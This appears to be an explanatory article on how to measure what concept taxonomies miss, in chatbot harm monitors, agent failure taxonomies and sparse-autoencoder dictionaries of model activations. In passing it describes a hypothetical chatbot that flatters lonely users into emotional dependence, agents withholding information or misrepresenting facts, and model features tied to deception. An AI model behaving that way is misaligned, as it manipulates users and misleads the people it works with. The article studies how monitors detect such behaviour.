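# How to measure what a concept taxonomy misses in an AI model's internals and outputs

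## What is a concept taxonomy for an AI system, and what can it miss?

A concept taxonomy is a fixed list or tree of named concepts that people use to label an AI system's inputs, outputs, or internals. People use taxonomies because nobody can read the raw material. By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025). A language model's internals are even harder to read because they are long rows of unlabeled numbers. With a taxonomy, an analyst can turn either into counts, such as the number of conversations about cooking or fraud. But the analyst then sees the material only in terms of the concepts on the list.

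A gap is a recurring concept or behaviour for which the taxonomy has no adequate category. A few hundred strange conversations of the same kind are probably a gap, but a single one is not. A gap signal is any measured quantity that somebody takes as evidence of a gap, such as a growing number of items filed under "other". One way to test whether a signal is reliable is a backtest, which means computing the signal only from data available before a revision of the taxonomy, then checking whether it pointed to what the revisers changed.

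### Features, uses, harms and failures

The least familiar taxonomies list concepts inside a model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are pieces of roughly a word, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own long list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. A single number in the list rarely represents anything a person could name. A common hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction, a pattern across all the numbers, and that a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list because these directions overlap slightly.

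A sparse autoencoder is a small network that people train to pull these patterns apart. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. One half, the encoder, turns a token's activations into a much longer row in which nearly every entry is zero. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each nonzero entry by a learned direction and adds up the results to approximate the original activations. Training penalises a poor approximation and also penalises too much activity in the long row. In symbols:

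x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, each f is the strength of that direction on this token (usually zero), and e is the remainder.

The learned set of directions is a sparse dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. A person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is active and tries to name it. In the largest of the three dictionaries, which had about 34 million features, one feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to discussions of neuroscience. Many features have no name, because nobody has examined them or because no description fits. The remainder e is not in the dictionary. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The remaining share, up to 35%, is the fraction of variance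 unexplained (FVU), which is squared reconstruction error divided by total variance. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call the unreconstructed part dark matter in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

Some taxonomies categorize how people use an AI system. Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages from a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic, and nearly 80% fell under Practical Guidance, Seeking Information or Writing. Categories of harm come largely from safety testing. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons that tests chatbots for 12 hazards, including violent crimes, defamation and breaches of privacy.

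Some taxonomies categorize agent failures. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task with tools, often alongside other agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven frameworks for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks. Their paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, lists 14 failure modes, which they call MAST. In one of these, information withholding, an agent has a fact that a teammate needs and does not pass it on.

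### How a language model does the labelling

Analysts usually have too much data to label uses, harms and failures by hand, so they use a large language model (LLM). They give it a prompt containing the category names, their definitions and the conversation, and it returns a label from the list. Chatterji and colleagues gave their LLM each message with part of the preceding conversation, and no human read either. Cemri and colleagues gave theirs the full record of an agent run, with definitions and examples, and it reached 94% accuracy against human labels.

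The prompt also has to specify how to label an item that fits no category. One prompt in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists six broad kinds of failure and instructs the model to mark anything that does not naturally fit them as "unmapped" and not to invent new kinds. "Unmapped" is a catch-all category, for items the named categories don't cover. "Other", "none" and "unclear" serve the same purpose elsewhere.

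The other rate is the share of items that a classifier puts in a catch-all category, usually called "other". It is only an estimate of the out-of-taxonomy rate, the true share of items that no named category fits, which is more useful for finding gaps. The other rate falls when the classifier puts an item that fits no named category into one anyway, and rises when it puts an item that does fit a named category into "other". Under forced-choice labelling, where every item must receive a named category, the other rate is always zero and gives no information about the out-of-taxonomy rate.

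### Four ways to miss something

A hypothetical company runs a general chatbot. Its software flags 10,000 conversations a week as possibly harmful, and an LLM gives each one exactly one of 13 labels. Twelve are AILuminate's hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, specialized advice and sexual content. The thirteenth is "other", which AILuminate does not have. In an ordinary week, the LLM labels 300 conversations, or 3%, as "other".

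Sometimes a taxonomy has no category for a behavior. Suppose the chatbot flatters lonely users and talks them out of seeing their friends, until they depend on it emotionally. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) mentions emotional dependence among the risks of conversational AI. But these conversations contain no crime, sexual content or talk of self-harm. A good classifier puts them in "other", while a worse one may put them under suicide and self-harm because that is the nearest category. Novelty detection methods, which flag items unlike anything the taxonomy or its training data covered, are meant for such cases.

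For example, the MAST taxonomy of agent failures was developed from teams of cooperating agents. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, 2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation, such as a buyer and a seller. They derived 20 failure modes and compared each with MAST. Some had a counterpart, some needed a sharper or different definition, and some had no counterpart. The researchers argue that existing taxonomies overlook misrepresentation and leaks because they focus on cooperative agents.

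A taxonomy can also miss a concept because the category that covers it is too broad. AILuminate's nonviolent crimes category includes fraud, theft, arson, drug offences, hacking and labour trafficking. Suppose the monitor assigns it 2,000 conversations in a typical week, give or take 200, and a new kind of scam grows from 10 conversations to 150. All 150 are labelled correctly, so the count for "other" doesn't change. The total for nonviolent crimes stays within its usual range, and nobody notices the scam. Some builders knowingly accept this loss. The small safety classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) has seven categories, made largely by merging AILuminate's twelve, partly because there was too little public training data for some hazards. Violence and weapons were merged into one category of physical harm, so a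 rise in that category could come from conversations about bar fights or about nerve gas.

A category's boundary can also be in the wrong place. Under AILuminate's definition of hate, a response may demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history, but not for sensitive personal characteristics. Suppose users generate a stream of abuse against journalists, some of it about their work and some about their ethnicity. A monitor using this definition would classify the ethnic abuse as hate and the rest as "other", or perhaps as defamation. The journalists would experience one campaign, but it would appear in the counts as two or three small, seemingly unrelated changes. Moving the boundary would help, but splitting hate into smaller categories would not. The boundary is not necessarily a mistake, since MLCommons wanted a minimum standard that many countries and companies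 could share.

Boundaries between categories can be unclear in harmless material too. Chatterji and colleagues classify a question about qualifying times for the Boston Marathon as Seeking Information and a request for a personal training plan as Practical Guidance, because the answer to the first is the same for everyone. A runner's question about whether she could realistically qualify by spring falls somewhere between the two.

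Finally, the designers may have left something out on purpose. Under AILuminate's guidance on medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, annotators check for a disclaimer and do not judge accuracy. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a drug but adds that the user should see a doctor therefore passes, and a monitor with the same definitions would pass it too. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark ignores, along with bias and environmental impact. The benchmark's predecessor, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), defined 13 hazard categories but had tests for only seven, with the other six put off to later versions. Such an exclusion differs from a missing category mostly in that it is documented, so a manager who sees only the weekly counts cannot tell the two apart.

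An "other" category can mix concepts that a taxonomy misses with concepts it covers under other headings. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, maps the categories of an older Arabic dataset to those of MLCommons. It puts misinformation, illegal activities and terrorism in "Others (harm)" because none of them corresponds to a single MLCommons category. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark has twelve categories, and none is for misinformation as such. But its definition of violent crimes includes terrorism, and illegal activities would fall under several categories. Treating everything in "Others (harm)" as uncovered would therefore overstate the gap.

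### A gap is relative to a purpose

Shelby and colleagues built their taxonomy to classify what the user is asking of the AI system, and left topics and harms to other layers of analysis. When they tried it on 294 new dialogues, they could label all 1,247 user turns and no new high-level category emerged, though full coverage is easier because the scheme has a place for uninterpretable utterances. The taxonomy is about as complete as one could ask for counting what people do with chatbots, but it is close to useless for spotting a new harm. For example, it correctly classifies both a request for how to sharpen a kitchen knife and a request for how to follow an ex-partner unnoticed as how-to instructions.

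Shelby and colleagues applied a test from Nickerson and co-authors' work on building taxonomies, which requires a taxonomy to classify all known objects in its domain and include all their relevant dimensions. Which dimensions are relevant depends on what the taxonomy is for. For example, the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* offers three schemes for AI incidents. One describes harms for public policymakers, another describes the technical causes of an incident, and the third, from MIT, covers who or what caused a risk, whether it was caused on purpose, and at what stage. Each of the three MIT attributes has "other" as a possible value.

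Whether a missing category leaves a gap in the twelve-category monitor also depends on where the monitor is used. AILuminate treats sexual content as a contextual hazard, which an organisation may switch off where such content does no harm. The company could drop the category on an adult fiction site without losing anything it cares about, but dropping it on a children's homework helper would leave a serious gap, even if the chatbot behaved the same way on both.

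A taxonomy's purpose matters just as much when it covers a model's internals. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, and warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A feature named "deception" may be adequate for a map of the concepts a model represents, but it isn't enough for a lie detector, which has to identify when the model is actually lying.

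### Three explanations for one number

Suppose the number of conversations the monitor labels "other" rises from 300 to 500 a week, taking the other rate from 3% to 5%. This is a clear gap signal, but at least three different events would produce the same figures.

The list may be missing a category. The extra 200 conversations are new and are cases of emotional dependence, which no category on the list covers.

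Or the classifier may be at fault. The company has switched to a newer LLM for the labelling, and each week the new one sends to "other" 200 fraud conversations that the old one would have filed correctly under nonviolent crimes. Users' behaviour hasn't changed. People who have built such systems would expect errors on this scale. Evaluator error was the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues observed in their own benchmark. They tuned the evaluator to let few violations through, and as a result it often marks acceptable responses as unsafe.

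The third possibility is a composition change, where the mix of users or inputs changes but behaviour within each group stays the same. Suppose 2% of business customers' flagged conversations fall under "other", compared with 8% of home users'. If home users account for a sixth of the flagged conversations, the overall rate is 3%. If their share grows to half, the overall rate rises to 5%, even though neither group's behaviour has changed.

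The same question applies to real usage figures. The share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to changing habits within each cohort of users, and less to the arrival of different users. The mix of users mattered more when they compared products. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in a study of Anthropic's Claude. They attribute the difference partly to different users and partly to the narrower range of conversations that the Claude study counted.

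More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The 8% among home users may come from a harm that the list has no category for, in which case the change in composition only made an old gap visible. Determining which explanations apply takes evidence beyond the "other" rate, such as human labels or a breakdown by group. An unusually large remainder in a sparse dictionary has the same three possible explanations: the dictionary lacks a concept, the encoder assigns the wrong strengths to directions the dictionary already has, or the text is unlike the text the dictionary was trained on.

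## How much of a model's internal activity does a sparse dictionary leave unexplained?

In a middle layer of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, a sparse dictionary with about 60 active features per token leaves between a fifth and a third of the variance unexplained. Other published figures range from 0.04% to 39%, partly because models and dictionaries differ and partly because the figures are shares of different quantities. The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

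### From reconstruction error to FVU

If x̂ is a dictionary's reconstruction of an activation x, the remainder, or error, is e = x − x̂. To turn e into a single number, researchers square its entries, add them up and average the result over many tokens. The same calculation for x − x̄, where x̄ is the average activation, gives the total variance, and FVU is the ratio:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

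If the total variance is 100 and the average squared error is 20, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.20. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that returned the average activation for every token would score 1. Activity reconstructed by unnamed features still counts as explained, so the share of activity that no named concept covers is usually larger than FVU.

The division matters because some parts of a model have much larger activations than others. *DifFRACT* (2026) covers 32 transcoders for a diffusion model. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they predict a component's output from its input. The typical size of those outputs varied about 13-fold between components, so plain squared error would have varied about 170-fold even if every transcoder had reconstructed its outputs equally well.

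*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) divides the error by the activation's squared length instead of the variance. The squared length is larger on average unless the average activation is zero. If x̄ had a squared length of 100 in the example above, the denominator would double and the same error would score about 0.10.

### One large direction can hide the rest

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and in many models activations vary far more along one direction than along any other. The cause is massive activations, which are very large values in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These values draw later layers' attention to those tokens and can depend very little on what the text is about.

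Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in the middle layers of ten language models, where the largest direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If w is that direction's share, FVU splits into two terms:

FVU = w × (FVU along the largest direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU everywhere else)

Their dictionaries reconstructed the largest direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes. What remains is the error everywhere else, multiplied by a very small number. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a dictionary could therefore explain 99.96% of the variance while leaving a third of everything outside one direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan found a similar gap in GPT-2 and in the vision model DINOv2:

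| Model | Variance in the largest direction | FVU | FVU outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 0.4% | about 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33% |
| DINOv2 | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34% |

The last column is the most useful for finding missing concepts. The largest direction is at most one concept, and may not be a concept at all.

Delisle and Tan also checked dictionaries that other groups have released. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's newer collection, FVU outside the largest direction was typically 2.1 times the overall figure, and for Qwen Scope it was about 99 times. But Qwen Scope's builders had left out extreme activations during training, and when Delisle and Tan left out about 0.8% of activations in the same way, the two figures came within about 3% of each other. The figures differ by only 2% to 5% for Llama Scope, OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, and the original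 Gemma Scope, which much of the research on unexplained activity uses.

Removing the largest direction before training and adding it back afterwards frees dictionary capacity for everything else. This cut the remaining error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. So massive activations explain why reported FVU can be so low, but not most of the error that a low FVU hides.

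### The rise in prediction loss

FVU measures how close a reconstruction is to the original, but not how much the difference affects the model's next-token predictions. To test that, researchers replace x with x̂ at one layer, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Delisle and Tan call this increase the splice cost. An increase of 0.1 means p falls by about 10% on a typical token.

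Many papers convert this increase into a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − normal loss) ÷ (loss with x deleted − normal loss)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.5 with the reconstruction, and rises to 12.0 when every entry of x is set to zero. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%, even though the reconstruction has cut the typical probability of the right token by about 39%. The score is high mainly because zeroing a whole layer's activations raises the loss so much. Some researchers replace x with its average instead, which raises it less. If the loss then rose only to 7.0, the same dictionary would score 90%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns against comparing scores that use different baselines.

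Loss recovered also does little to distinguish one dictionary from another. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it stayed between 0.98 and 0.997 for a set of Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, even though some were trained on a hundred times more data than others. These dictionaries had roughly 1,000 to 2,000 features active per token, which makes a high score easier to reach.

A more informative measure is how much training the model has in effect lost. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that when OpenAI researchers inserted a dictionary with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

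### Why the two measures disagree

Activations can vary a great deal along a direction without affecting the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and co-authors in which a dictionary trained only on reconstruction used 593 features for the highest-variance direction at one site, while a dictionary trained to preserve the output used two. Interfering with that direction had no effect on the output except at the first token. A dictionary that missed part of such a direction would have a higher FVU, but the loss would not increase.

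Even a dictionary with a low FVU could change what the model says, if the small part it misses affects the model's choice of words. In a 2026 report that Shi and colleagues discuss, Gurnee and co-authors took vectors for individual concepts and separated out the component that most affects which words the model produces. This component held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector. The report used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

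Loss also does not capture some changes, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If a reconstruction shifts probability among the other tokens but leaves that one the same, the loss does not change. Some researchers therefore use KL divergence to compare the full sets of probabilities.

Errors of the same size can also change a model's predictions by different amounts. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the originals. For dictionaries of the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. He called the errors pathological. If he was right, dictionaries were systematically losing something the model's predictions depended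 on, and lowering FVU might not fix this.

Later work mostly explained the gap. Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, that changed the baseline. They moved an activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction, and the gap disappeared. This is probably because a random direction among hundreds of dimensions has little to do with how real activations differ, so later layers barely respond to it. On this reading, random noise is unusually harmless, and dictionary errors are about as harmful as any other realistic change. Gurnee's measurements still show that FVU alone cannot predict the damage, because the direction of the error matters as well as its size.

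### Splitting the error with a linear map

Engels and colleagues used a four-step method to measure how much of the error linear regression could predict from the original activation.

1. Run the model on text and compute the error e for each token. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and skipped the first 200 tokens of each, which dictionaries find easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations.
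2. On 150,000 of these, fit the matrix B that makes Bx as close as possible to e.
3. On the remaining 97,000, split each error into a linear part, Bx, and a nonlinear part, e − Bx.
4. Add the linear part to the reconstruction and compute FVU again. Since x − (x̂ + Bx) = e − Bx, only the nonlinear part is left. Its share of the total variance is the nonlinear FVU.

In the example with a total variance of 100 and an error of 20, suppose the linear map predicts 12 of the 20. The nonlinear part is then the remaining 8. FVU is 0.20, nonlinear FVU is 0.08, and the map predicts 60% of the error.

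Suppose the model has a direction for Welsh text and the dictionary does not. On Welsh text, the error includes however much of that direction was in x. If the direction barely overlaps with the others, a linear map can predict this part of the error from x. But many dictionaries also set a feature to zero when its strength is below a threshold, which makes the error jump at the threshold, and no linear map can reproduce a jump. The linear part of the error may therefore contain directions the dictionary has yet to learn, while the nonlinear part probably comes more from the dictionary's own mistakes.

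A linear map can always predict the activation x from itself, so any part of the error e = x − x̂ that it fails to predict must come from the reconstruction x̂. Nonlinear FVU therefore measures how far the reconstruction departs from a linear function of the activation. It is only meaningful alongside FVU, because a useless dictionary that returned the mean activation x̄ for every token would have a nonlinear FVU of 0 but an FVU of 1.

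The map does more than correct the length of the reconstructions. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, so a map could recover some error just by stretching them. If the map did only that, Bx would point in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but Engels and colleagues found about 0.5.

The researchers also tested the method on data whose features they knew. They treated a dictionary's reconstructions as the real activations, hid some features from the dictionary, and added random noise to its output to imitate its mistakes. The method's estimate of those mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with this noise. The estimate had a correlation of only 0.14 with noise added to the activations themselves, which imitates structure too dense for a sparse dictionary. But the method worked less well, even without noise, when they built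 the data from random vectors instead of real dictionary directions. How the method splits the error is reasonable evidence about its sources, though the boundary between the two parts is approximate.

### What changes with width, sparsity and layer

Engels and colleagues applied the method to 329 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error. That share fell as dictionaries became wider (had more features in total) and as more features were active per token.

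At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, wider dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error but left nonlinear FVU roughly constant, as long as the number of active features per token stayed the same. Nonlinear FVU fell when more features were active. In the running example, a wider dictionary might reduce the linear part from 12 to 6, which cuts the total error from 20 to 14. The linear map would then predict 43% of the error instead of 60%, even though the nonlinear part is still 8.

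For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features, Shi and colleagues quote the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted, where n is the number of features:

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

This gives about 0.31 for 16,384 features, 0.25 for 131,072 and 0.22 for a million. In the dictionary with 16,384 features, the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal, so each was about 0.15. If the nonlinear part stays near 0.15 as the dictionary grows, a 64-fold increase in width reduces the linear part to somewhat over 0.06.

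The curve levels off at 0.186, above the nonlinear part of the error, so if the trend continued, even a very large dictionary would leave some linear error. But nobody has measured dictionaries that large. As Shi and colleagues point out, a constant in a fitted curve describes one method at the widths tested and does not prove that the error is irreducible.

The pattern is also less clear at other layers. At layers 5 and 19 of the smaller Gemma model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as the dictionaries got wider, though Gemma Scope has fewer dictionaries to compare at those layers.

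Large and small dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues could predict the size of a large dictionary's error on a token fairly well by multiplying a small dictionary's error by a constant. They could also predict 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared size of the error from the activation alone. Researchers can therefore get a good idea of where a planned dictionary will do badly by training a small one first.

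To test whether the encoder was picking the wrong strengths for the right directions, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions fixed and used a slower search, called gradient pursuit, to choose the active features and their strengths. This lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part of the error, so a better encoder of this kind would not solve the problem.

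Leaving out the nonlinear part also hurts the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Why width may stop helping

Gao and co-authors at OpenAI, who fitted a curve of this kind to GPT-4, suspected that activations contain a component with no sparse structure, similar to random noise. They tested how well dictionaries reconstruct pure noise. According to the exponents that Shi and colleagues report, doubling the dictionary's width reduces the error by about 3% on random Gaussian data and about 16% on activations from GPT-2 small. If part of a real activation resembles the Gaussian data, adding features will barely reduce the error on that part.

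Zaher and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of the data. If a concept such as the day of the week lies on a circle, a dictionary of straight directions can only approximate it piece by piece. They fitted a curve to each of the 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models, using 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries. They then estimated how many independent ways the activations vary at each layer (the intrinsic dimension) and how strongly the activations curve. These measures predicted how much a layer gained from a wider dictionary better than the layer's depth alone did.

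In a language model, dimension and curvature change together from layer to layer, so Zaher and colleagues also trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary each separately. Dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionaries got wider, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width.

The evidence for a true floor is weaker. Most Gemma layers have only two dictionary widths in common, which is too few to fit a floor, and few layers have more. Curvature also need not produce a floor, because enough short straight lines can approximate a circle to any accuracy. Shi and colleagues make the same point about curved features. At the dictionary widths people actually train, though, whether there is a true floor may not matter much.

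### Dictionaries for clinical text

O'Neill and colleagues tried to reduce the error in a different way, by training dictionaries on a narrower range of text. They used about 195,000 medical questions with answers, or roughly 50 million tokens, to train dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They compared these with Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were trained on general text. Their dictionaries for the larger model had between 16,384 and about a million features.

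The clinical dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance, whatever the number of active features, and recovered more of the model's loss. O'Neill and colleagues think that a general dictionary uses its limited features on common patterns. On medical text, one Gemma Scope dictionary had features for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an", while the clinical dictionary had features for infectious mononucleosis and taste.

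The clinical dictionaries' error was also harder to predict with a linear map, as one would expect if these dictionaries had learned directions that the general ones lacked. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. But they also report a higher nonlinear FVU, which their formula defines as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error, so the nonlinear part grew even as the total error shrank. In the running example, the error might fall from 20 to 14 while the linear part drops from 12 to 3 and the nonlinear part rises from 8 to 11. This weakens their conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain needs.

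It's also hard to say how much of the gain comes from the medical content. About 183,000 of the questions come from a single collection of entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the material into a uniform format, so a dictionary trained on it could do well partly by learning how multiple-choice exams are written. The dictionaries are unlikely to have memorised individual questions, because training covered the text only about once. But the paper doesn't describe a separate set of test questions or any test on general text, and a clinical dictionary might well do worse than Gemma Scope on text unrelated to medicine.

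The comparison shows that FVU depends on both the dictionary and the text used to measure it, so the same model can look well or poorly explained depending on the text.

### How much of the computation is missing

Transcoders are meant to help explain how a model reaches an answer by covering the steps between layers as well as the activations at one layer. Shi and colleagues report results from Ameisen and co-authors (2025), who built a transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer model. Each feature takes its input from one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how features influence one another and the final answer. Wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong, they added an error node containing the difference, so that the graph reproduced the model exactly.

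They then measured how much of the influence in the graph ran through features. Features accounted for 61%, compared with 37% when they used a separate transcoder for each layer with the same total number of features. The other 39% ran through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. This figure measures influence along paths, so it is not comparable with an FVU of 0.39, which measures unexplained variance. A small error early in the model can affect many later steps.

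Error nodes can be essential even in small models. Marks and co-authors used sparse autoencoders to build similar graphs of how Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, matches verbs to their subjects. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

The least favourable figure is based on human judgement. Lindsey and co-authors (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

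## When does unexplained activity point to a missing concept?

High reconstruction error can mean that a concept is missing from the dictionary, or only that the text is unlike the dictionary's training data. Low error doesn't prove that the dictionary is complete, because some missing concepts hardly affect the error.

### Three gaps inside the model

An analyst who relies on a dictionary can miss a model's direction for Welsh text in three ways. The concept may be absent, meaning that no feature or small group of features picks out Welsh. The dictionary may have a Welsh feature that nobody has named. Or it may have a feature named "Welsh" that misfires, for example by staying silent on Welsh poetry or by also firing on Breton. (A feature fires on a token when its strength there is above zero.)

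FVU can rise when a concept is missing, but it is an average over all tokens, so a gap that affects few of them is easy to miss. Suppose Welsh accounts for one token in 10,000, and the missing direction adds 0.20 to FVU on those tokens. Overall FVU then rises by 0.0001 × 0.20, from 0.20 to 0.20002, while FVU on Welsh text alone doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. The analyst therefore has to measure FVU separately on the text where a gap seems likely.

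FVU doesn't reveal unnamed features, because whatever they reconstruct counts as explained. One remedy is to recompute FVU without them. If the total variance is 100, and the error is 20 with all features and 45 with only the named ones, FVU rises from 0.20 to 0.45. The increase of 0.25 is roughly what the unnamed features contribute. The estimate is rough because features overlap and a feature with a wrong name still counts as named.

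Some features are also hard to name. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) discuss an argument by Cammarata (2026) about a unit in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. The unit may detect a single shape that cats and cars share and that has no everyday name, though it looks like a mixture of two concepts. A combination of features can also represent a concept. In Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found one feature for forms of "add" and another for verbs about sorting. The tokens on which both fire include "add", "insert" and "delete", a group that neither name suggests.

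A misfiring feature usually doesn't change FVU either, because other features compensate for it. The two best-known causes of misfiring are feature splitting and feature absorption.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrow features in a large dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller dictionary. A feature for days of the week might become seven features, one for each day. FVU may fall slightly, since a direction for Monday fits Monday better than a general one does, but the split has not uncovered a missing concept. An analyst who gives the old name to the most similar new feature could label a feature "weekday" when it fires only on Mondays.

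In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on some of its own examples because a more specific feature's direction has come to include the general one. Suppose d₁ is the direction for "starts with s" and d₂ is the direction that distinguishes words starting with "st". Reconstructing "stone" takes d₁ + d₂, which means two active features. If the second feature's direction becomes d₁ + d₂, that feature can reconstruct "stone" alone. Training favours this solution because it gives the same reconstruction with fewer active features. FVU therefore does not change, even though the "starts with s" feature no longer fires on "stone".

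Zhang and colleagues measured absorption in 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, using 168,964 vocabulary tokens made of English letters. A simple linear classifier could identify a token's first letter from the model's activations with 95.8% accuracy, so the model clearly represents first letters. But in one dictionary with about 4,000 features, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s". On 306 of these, a feature for the fragment "st" fired instead. That feature also fires on "estanding", so it is not just a narrower version of the "s" feature.

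Absorption depended heavily on how many features were active. Half of the dictionaries were top-k dictionaries, which keep only the k strongest features on each token. When k was between 20 and 40, the widest of these, with about 65,000 features, absorbed 22% to 32% of the tokens that the linear classifier got right. When k was 160 or more, no top-k dictionary absorbed more than 2.4%.

The other half were ReLU dictionaries, in which any feature with a positive score fires. When fewer than about 50 features were active on average, their letter features fired on only 9% to 70% of the right tokens, but no other feature took their place on the rest. These dictionaries had no adequate feature for the letter, so a high miss rate alone cannot show whether a concept is absorbed or absent. Across the dictionaries, the overall miss rate correlated with absorption at only 0.15, compared with 0.95 for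 misses where another feature took the letter feature's place.

Features can also fire too broadly. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. In 95% of cases, fewer than 70% of the tokens that feature fired on belonged to the letter. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect something closer to "b near the start".

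Ordinary tests of a feature's name can hide this problem. One description of the "b" feature had an F1 score of 0.93 on a small test sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that are flagged), and a perfect match scores 1. The sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group instead of their true proportions, which favours broad descriptions.

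### Leaving the tench out of training

The most direct way to find out whether a missing concept leaves a trace is to omit a known concept deliberately. Zhang and colleagues did this with Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, one of which is the tench, a freshwater fish. They passed the photographs through a vision model called DINOv3 and trained dictionaries on its activations, some with all ten classes and some without the tench. They didn't change DINOv3, and a linear classifier could pick out tench from its activations with an error of about 1 in 100,000, so the concept was missing only from the dictionaries trained without it.

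They then searched each dictionary for the feature, or the combination of features firing together, that best matched the tench. When the training data included tench, a single top-k feature reached an F1 of 0.98. Without tench, the best combination still reached 0.80. For ReLU dictionaries, leaving out tench lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.74. The combination that scored 0.74 found only 61% of the tench, though 94% of what it flagged was tench.

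Features learned from other classes can therefore substitute for much of a missing concept. They probably also reconstruct part of the activity that a tench feature would have explained, which would reduce the reconstruction error. It is unclear by how much, because the experiment measured how well features match a class, not reconstruction error.

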